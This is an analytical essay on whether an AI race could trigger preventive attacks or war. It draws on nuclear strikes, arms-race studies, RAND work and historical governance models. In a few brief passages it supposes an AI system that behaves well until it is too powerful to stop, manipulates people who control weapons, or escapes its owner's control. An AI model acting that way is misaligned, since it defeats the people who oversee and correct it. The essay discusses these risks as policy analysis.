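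### Preventive attacks on the wrong target

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2014 that most sudden shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A state would not start a programme that its rival could see and would attack, so there would be no war. War becomes possible when a state can hope to hide its programme until the weapon is ready, because rivals who know this may attack on suspicion alone.

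The easier it is to win a preventive war, the less evidence a government needs before starting one. In the earlier example, a weapons programme shifts power by 0.4 and a war costs 0.3, so an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker is at least 75% sure that the programme exists. If an easier war costs only 0.1, the attacker needs to be only 25% sure, and three out of four attacks made at that level of confidence would target a programme that didn't exist. Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

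AI projects would be easy to misjudge in this way, since a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers speed itself the danger because it leads developers to cut corners. Kreps is probably right about transparency, but a faster race would also make the shift in power more sudden, and sudden shifts make bargaining fail.

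### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for an attack on an AI project. Israel's air force destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it had started operating. Using Iraqi documents and interviews, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid without firmly deciding to build a bomb, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for one. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with much more money and staff. It had to use uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder, but inspectors did not know about it. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

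Israel's next strike was more successful. In September 2007 it destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria's leader, Bashar al-Assad, to deny that the reactor had existed and avoid retaliating. Syria does not seem to have rebuilt it, and civil war broke out there four years later.

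The attack on Iran in June 2025 was far larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed leading scientists and generals, and Iran answered with hundreds of missiles. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on two enrichment plants, at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site. A ceasefire followed two days later. By then the war had killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later said one to two years.

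Iran then stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres have therefore already been attacked in a war, though not to stop their owners from developing a new technology.

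The United States considered attacking two larger rivals but decided against it. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet bomb test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. President Eisenhower raised the idea privately in 1953, but by early 1955 his administration had rejected preventive war as official policy. One reason was that an attack might not have worked. A 1949 military study estimated that dropping all the bombs in the American war plan would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

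In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China's nuclear programme, or at least tolerate an American attack on it. Khrushchev was not interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September President Johnson's advisers agreed to let China go ahead with its test, which took place a month later. They expected a small shift in power and high risks from an attack, the two conditions under which the bargaining model predicts peace.

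In a 2010 statistical study, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000 to find out when one attacked the other's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. This was more likely if the two had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies were far apart. Including attacks that governments considered and rejected makes the study more useful, because actual attacks were rare and many took place during wars that had started for other reasons. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s.

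From Washington's point of view, all three conditions apply to China, which fought American troops in Korea. But the targets in the study did not yet have nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq, Syria or Iran when Israel and the United States bombed them. The United States and China could each respond to an attack on their AI projects with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

### Whether arms races lead to war

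A race may also make war more likely even if no state decides to attack a rival's programme. The best-known evidence is a 1979 study by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 (82%) led to war, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

Later researchers found that this result depended heavily on how Wallace had counted. He treated each pair of countries as a separate case, so the two world wars accounted for many of the wars in his data. His measure of an arms race could also give a high score when only one of the two states was arming quickly. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined disputes that belonged to the same war and counted a build-up only when both sides were arming. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up led to war, and that ten of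 the 13 wars did not follow one.

Susan Sample reviewed the debate in the late 1990s and found that arms races were linked to a higher chance of war before 1945, but found no such link afterwards, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. Even the earlier link might not be causal, since states that expect a war will arm for it. The statistics therefore give some reason to worry about arms races in general, but much less reason to expect a race between two nuclear powers to end in war.

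### What RAND found about AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to AGI in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded from three scenarios that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one.

A later version of the paper uses four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

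- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective the available kinds of attack would be
- how much they would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including one in which it makes extreme demands once it is stronger

The first and third are the two sides of the inequality. The second matters because an attack that fails leaves the shift in place and may make the rival angrier. The fourth matters because a state loses little when a friendly neighbour becomes stronger. American officials never planned to bomb Britain or France, though both had nuclear weapons long before North Korea.

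The United States and China have reason to avoid war with each other, because either could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, and a few strikes on data centres would not destroy what the other country's researchers know. The size of the shift in power that AI would cause is much less certain. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

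The finding about monopolies is plausible because a state that already had AGI would know what it was worth and might have new weapons to keep it from others. A state that was behind would have more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger opponent over a technology whose effects nobody had yet seen. The nuclear record partly supports this. Israel had its own nuclear weapons when it attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran, so it was protecting a regional monopoly. But the United States had a global monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

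The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still concludes that war is unlikely, but it compares preventive attacks, whereas the working paper compared preventive wars. Preventive attacks include many more actions, because a cyberattack or a single missile strike may not lead to war. The low estimate still applies only to war, so it doesn't show that limited attacks are unlikely.

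War may be more likely than RAND expects. Rendall and colleagues accept that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A secret cyberattack could also make one side overconfident because it wouldn't know that its forces no longer worked properly.

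### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

RAND's low estimate depends on nuclear deterrence continuing to work, and Fearon argues in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues that it would. Before nuclear weapons, a country could destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army, so the larger economy usually had the advantage. Now even a poor country like North Korea, with 7% as many people as the United States, can deter an invasion. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and the side that cares more can win. Even very fast economic growth from AI would therefore not let a country conquer a nuclear power.

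AI could change this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The attacker in a first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make it harder by using decoys or by choosing locations at random, which even a superintelligence could not predict.

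A perfect defence would be even harder to build. An enemy could send more missiles, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles by smuggling in small bombs or placing bombs on the seabed near ports. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences.

Others think a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. LawAI, a research institute, is less sure that AGI would undermine deterrence, but expects countries to take large risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

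Fearon's argument about weapons is the stronger one. A leader planning a first strike needs near certainty, and greater intelligence cannot provide that if the plan depends on hidden information and on thousands of machines that nobody has tested together. But he concedes that he has no answer if AI could manipulate the people who control the weapons. His countermeasures also take time. A country can design new submarines or move warheads closer to their targets over several years, but it might not be able to during a transition that lasts a few months. He also relies partly on encryption to protect commands to nuclear forces, and AI companies have since found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. The printed tables of random codes he also suggests would not have those weaknesses.

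A government might not be sure that deterrence would survive, even if it would. Fearon expects such a government to build more weapons or change how it deploys them, which would create other dangers. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that what leaders expect of AI matters more for peace than what it can do.

### Taiwan

A war over AI might start over Taiwan's chip factories, since China claims Taiwan as its territory. Such a dispute would resemble Powell's case, in which states fight over something that makes its owner stronger. If computing power determines who gets superintelligence first, neither side can easily give way, because a concession would weaken its position in every later dispute.

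China could also slow American AI by blockading Taiwan, without attacking the United States directly. Export controls have already cut China off from many of the chips made there, so it would lose less than the United States if production stopped. But a blockade would risk a war with the United States, and there is no good public evidence that Chinese leaders think about Taiwan mainly in terms of AI. Rendall and colleagues claim only that a race would add to existing tensions and so make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

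AI could affect the military balance there as well. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an invasion. Dispersing those forces and making them more mobile would make them less vulnerable, but only if it happened in time. Mueller points out that if the United States and China went to war over Taiwan for other reasons, each might attack the other's AI industry.

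### How the leading country could make an attack less likely

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. A country can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack. He notes that threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. A country that is losing the race might also accept equal damage to both sides' AI projects, because its own project is worth less than its rival's.

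RAND's "rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, is mainly protective. Inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, it calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its rivals. It is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down. It would lower the risk of war because attacks on American AI would achieve less, and because the United States would have less reason to attack China, since it could expect to survive even if China got ahead.

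Protecting data centres would do less to reassure China if the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither side would suddenly lose all its power. He proposes protected data centres, a promise not to attack, better intelligence about Chinese AI, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling behind.

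*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. This is a commitment problem, and Patell and Guest think AI makes it harder in two ways. Consequences that deter a country from breaking a promise today may not deter it once it is far richer and more powerful. Its leaders may also change, or may want different things once they can dominate everyone else.

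Many ordinary signals of good faith fail for these reasons. If the United States spent $100 billion on a gesture of goodwill, other countries could not tell from it whether the US government was aggressive, because an aggressive government would also be willing to spend that much to avoid being attacked before it could dominate the world. A public promise is slightly better, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a country that dominated all others might not care about its reputation.

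Patell and Guest see more promise in measures that make breaking the commitment costly or difficult. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, though they would have to be valuable enough to matter to a country with superintelligence. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, so that, at best, the models would refuse to help violate it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals could not easily check whether the United States had secretly trained another model.

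Restraint becomes more practical if rivals are uncertain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose Chinese leaders think each of these is 50% likely if the previous ones are true. They would then see a one-in-eight chance of disaster. If American promises halved their estimate that the United States would use its advantage against them, the chance of disaster would fall to one in 16. That might be enough to make waiting look better than war. The promises also wouldn't have to last forever if China expected to catch up eventually.

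Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. If people could verify that an AI system would carry out an agreement whatever its owner later wanted, a rising state could credibly promise not to use its strength. But states would need such a system before the shift in power, when AI might not yet be reliable enough.

### Why convincing leaders may raise the risk

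These findings suggest that persuading governments to take superintelligence seriously could make their leaders more willing to attack. According to the later RAND paper, as quoted by Anthropic co-founder Clark, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark describes this as a trap, since few people would want to leave leaders uninformed about how powerful AI could become.

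Beliefs matter so much in the bargaining model because leaders weigh the losses from war against the value of what is at stake. In the nuclear example, the losses from a nuclear war were ten times the value of the dispute. If leaders come to believe that their country's independence depends on the outcome, they may value what is at stake ten times as highly, which makes all the losses a tenth as large by comparison. A shift in power of 0.9 would then justify a strike as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 87%, up from a limit of 6% before.

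A RAND exercise gives a little evidence that people do respond this way. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. But a more aggressive response need not mean an attack, and participants in an exercise don't have to live with the results of their choices.

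Saying nothing about superintelligence would probably not make the world safer for long. Company heads already tell the public that it is coming, and a government that ignored them might change its mind suddenly during a crisis, when it had the least time to negotiate. Until then, the government would also have done little to protect its data centres or prevent a loss of control.

The risk of an attack also depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. They have the most reason to attack a rival's project if they think superintelligence will be decisive and will obey whoever builds it. If they think its maker may lose control of it, they have less reason to expect the rival to gain lasting power, but they may still want to destroy the project for their own safety. However, a rival that sees the same danger also has a reason to stop. If it agrees to a limit because it fears its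 own AI, its promise is easier to believe than a promise not to use an advantage.

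## Which features decide the response, and how superintelligence compares

Leaders have believed that many technologies were high-stakes, but they funded some, restricted others, and bombed facilities to stop a few. Seven features seem to explain much of why their responses differed.

A technology attracts private money if its makers can keep the gains, and it meets opposition if the harm falls on other people who can organise. Harm that is visible before a disaster gives officials a reason to write rules. A large expected first-mover advantage pushes states to race, or to attack a rival that is about to pull ahead. If entry is expensive, only a few parties have to agree on a limit. They can check on each other if the work is visible from outside, and they give up less if they can ban the military uses and keep the civilian ones.

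The table gives rough judgements for six technologies and marks the entries for superintelligence that are in dispute.

| | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering | Encryption | Internet | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The states that own them | Utilities and their customers | Patients and companies | Businesses and users | Almost everyone | The owner first, then perhaps everyone (disputed) |
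| Who bears the harm | Enemies, or everyone in a large war | People near the plants | Laboratory workers, then the public | Spy agencies and victims of crime | Users | Possibly everyone, including the owner (disputed) |
| Harm visible before disaster | Yes, after Hiroshima | Yes, from smaller accidents | Partly, from animal tests | Rarely | Not at first | Partly (disputed) |
| Expected first-mover advantage | Large | Small | Moderate | Small | Moderate, for companies | Very large (disputed) |
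| Cost of entry | Very high | Very high | Low | Low | Falling | Very high at first, low for copies |
| Can outsiders observe the work | Large plants and tests | Yes | Very little | No | Cables and servers | Chips, but not algorithms (disputed) |
| Can states separate civilian and military uses | Partly | Partly | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Main response | Investment, restriction and conflict | Investment, then restriction | A pause, then investment under rules | Restriction, which mostly failed | Investment | Investment, with light restriction so far |

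### The case for each superintelligence entry

The owner of a superintelligence would gain first, because they could sell its work or use it against rivals. Whether anyone else gained would depend largely on the owner. A loss of control could harm everyone, so *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues that a race is bad even for the likely winner. The paper acknowledges that this holds only if the danger outweighs the prize, and expresses less confidence that the racers take the danger into account.

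Some harm is already visible. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how badly designed experiments in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. It also cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But the entry is disputed because a system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop might give no warning.

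Visible harm may also need to be dramatic to prompt regulation. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* links the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to the weapons' mass, indiscriminate effects. AGI is "non-kinetic", meaning it does not work by physical force, so its dangers may be harder to picture. Still, states agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before any disaster had happened there.

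The size of the first-mover advantage is disputed partly because countries are competing in more than one race. RAND distinguishes five: developing AGI, using AI in the armed forces, adopting it across the economy, dominating the world market for it, and managing its risks. A country could develop AGI first and still lose the other four. But if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the other races would hardly matter.

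Experts also disagree about how high AI's barriers to entry are. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats low barriers and fast spread as AI's key difference from nuclear technology. But Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that both require very advanced technology and expertise. The two papers seem to describe different stages. Training a leading model takes a data centre worth billions of dollars, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and better algorithms keep making it cheaper to reach the same level. Superintelligence would therefore be hard to build at first, like the atomic bomb, but easy to spread some years later, like encryption.

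Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons, to see whether outsiders could observe the work and whether inspectors could tell civilian from military uses. They counted a technology more than once if its features had changed over time, which gave 29 cases. In five cases, the civilian and military versions looked alike and the technology was widespread. States reached an agreement in only one of the five, germ weapons, and that agreement has no inspectors. Civilian and military nuclear plants also look alike, but they are isolated from the rest of the economy, so a state can let inspectors into an enrichment plant without revealing much about its tanks or its other industries.

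Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit AI to fail, as such attempts did for cyber weapons and drones. This may be too pessimistic for superintelligence, because they had military uses of AI in mind. A ban on superintelligence would cover civilian projects too, so inspectors would need to tell forbidden training runs from permitted ones, which they could partly do by size, rather than military projects from civilian ones. Inspections could still expose unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what they own. States could then respond only after a violation, as Vaynman and Volpe accept, and that would be too late with an uncontrolled superintelligence.

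### Which features matter most

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power rely on the same physics and some of the same facilities, but the United States tightened its rules for power stations through the 1970s while it kept building warheads. Being first with a new reactor brought little advantage, and people living nearby bore much of the danger, while falling behind the Soviet Union in warheads frightened the whole country.

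The US government wanted to stop both nuclear weapons and strong encryption from spreading. It had far more success with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large factories, than with encryption, which anyone with a computer can copy.

These two comparisons suggest that governments' willingness to limit a technology depends largely on how much they expect to gain from having it first, while their ability to limit it depends on how expensive it is to develop and how easily others can see the work. Governments have a strong motive to race for superintelligence, but they could probably limit it for as long as it requires enormous data centres. The visibility of these data centres also makes conflict easier, because rivals can find and attack them.

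*The Tragedy of Productivity* rates AI against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight features and finds AI harder to limit on most of them. One feature is whether substitutes exist. Armies that gave up poison gas could use other weapons, but nothing else does what advanced AI could do. Another is reputation, since leading in AI brings a state prestige, while using germ weapons would disgrace it. The ratings are one author's judgement, and the prestige could fade, since more Americans now view AI negatively than positively.

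### Four historical models for governing AI

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people already wanted to govern AI in similar ways. Sam Altman, for example, had proposed an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Vermeer also wanted cases that differed from each other. His study covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

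The internet had the least government control. The US government funded the early research and the main academic network, then handed the network over to private companies in 1995. Engineers set the technical standards through open discussion and once refused a government request to make wiretapping easier. This light control worked partly because few people saw any threat to human safety when the internet began.

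Vermeer treats encryption as a warning. In the 1970s the NSA tried and failed to end public funding for research on codes. It then consulted academics, who accepted a limited national security review of their work. Over the next two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but banks and online shops came to depend on strong encryption, and the agreement broke down. The National Academies criticized the controls in a 1996 report, and the government dropped most of them within a few years. Determined foreign users had obtained strong encryption anyway. The weaker versions that companies made for export left security flaws, some of which were discovered as late as 2023.

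Genetic engineering is a more mixed case. Vermeer thinks the 1974 pause worked because a small group of researchers agreed on a narrow set of safety questions. Editing the genes of human embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, which violated Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about his work but did not stop him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

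Vermeer does not recommend a single model. His suggestions depend on how AI develops:

| If AI turns out to be | Suggested model |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology, with an international agency that also shares the benefits |
| Low-risk | The internet, with some public funding and standards set by the private sector |
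| Very dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering, with shared norms and trusted scientific bodies, and caution about controls like those on encryption |

Superintelligence fits the nuclear model as long as it needs giant data centres, and the genetic engineering model once it no longer does. This shift is worrying because a single scientist was able to break the norm against editing embryos. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as having no military use, but only because he treats biological weapons separately. The Soviet Union used genetic engineering to develop such weapons.

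He doubted that a moratorium on AI could succeed without agreement about the risks, but thought an incident might change this if it made the public starkly aware of them. The attacks of summer 2026 were a mild test of that idea. Over the following months, companies called for a slower pace and signed a voluntary accord, and one delayed a training run, but no government imposed a moratorium.

### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

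*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. These works cover the invention of the bomb and early attempts to control it, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz finds that these works use the analogy in three main ways. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, as the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction does. Some use nuclear history as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies kept up with the Manhattan Project despite its security. He therefore argues against leaving AI safety research until just before someone builds a powerful system, because close rivals would leave little time for it. Others use the Baruch Plan to show that governments have taken radical ideas seriously before, even though the plan failed.

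The works largely agree on where the comparison with nuclear technology fails. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium, and it is changing faster than nuclear technology did. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments took control of nuclear work early. No event has yet persuaded governments that AI is dangerous, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Most of the researchers who discuss the term "arms race" reject it as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses.

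Researchers disagree more about verification. Many doubt that inspectors could monitor AI well enough, but Mauricio Baker argued in a 2023 study that verification might be manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Others add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear technology can spread like a released AI model.

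Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is valuable in itself. That is reasonable, but Hatz reviewed only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the writers were bound to think the comparison worth making.

### What a few famous cases can show

The recombinant DNA pause is one well-documented case, which is enough to prove that scientists can voluntarily stop promising research but not to estimate how often they would.

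Even several cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If each of six independent disputes over a technology had a 39% chance of leading to war, there would still be about a 5% chance that states avoided war in all six. So six peaceful outcomes would not rule out a fairly high risk of war.

People also tend to forget technologies that alarmed governments but never became powerful, so the cases they remember are not typical. From 1972 to 1995, American intelligence agencies spent about $20 million on psychic spying, partly because they had heard that the Soviet Union was working on it, but few people mention this in debates about AI. Suppose that 100 technologies alarmed governments and ten turned out to be powerful. If people remember all ten but only five of the other 90, the alarm will seem justified in two-thirds of the cases they know, when it was justified in a tenth of all cases.

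Forgetting failed technologies also distorts the evidence about how people respond. Governments react to what they believe about a technology, so one that never worked can still show how fear leads to spending. Leaving out such cases probably makes crash programmes look more successful than they are.

The atomic bomb also provides the best-known examples of a crash programme, a race against a rival that had dropped out, a failed plan for international control, a lasting treaty and preventive attacks on a weapons programme. These examples all involve one technology, and many of them come from one rivalry, so they are much weaker evidence than five examples from different technologies would be.

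The cases are also not independent. The Soviet Union rushed to build a bomb because the United States had used one, and its first bomb copied the American design. People also imitate earlier responses on purpose. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and in 2024 a congressional commission asked for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. Some of the similarity between AI and earlier technologies therefore comes from people copying history, and does not show that the same causes produced it.

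Vaynman and Volpe partly avoid this problem because they tried to include every weapons technology of the modern era, not just the famous ones. But their cases cannot show what states would do about a weapon that might escape its owner's control.

### If people and organisations set the pace

A different objection is that most of these comparisons assume AI will change the world quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They criticise AI company heads for ignoring these bottlenecks, and say some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake by focusing on slowing AI's capabilities. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

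Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expected transformative effects to take decades and considered superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In 2026, with Bommasani, they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled, because METR measured well-specified tasks.

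If they are right, conflict becomes the least likely of the three responses. In the earlier bargaining example, a sudden shift in power of 0.4 could cause a war. Spread evenly over 20 years, the same shift is 0.02 a year, which the rising state could offset with small concessions. But leaders would have to expect a gradual shift, since a government that expected a sudden one might attack anyway.

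Investment would probably continue, with more spent on helping organisations use AI and less on winning a single prize. Restriction would continue too, because professional rules and regulators help slow AI's spread. But there would be less reason to ban advanced AI or keep it from other countries. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls such non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It instead recommends resilience, meaning spreading defences across society.

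The view is more persuasive about how fast AI will change workplaces than about why loss of control should not worry us. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 account of how people and AI would divide up work does not cover superintelligent systems. An AI system that escaped would not have to wait for organisations to adopt it, and the models behind the attacks in the summer of 2026 had not been released.
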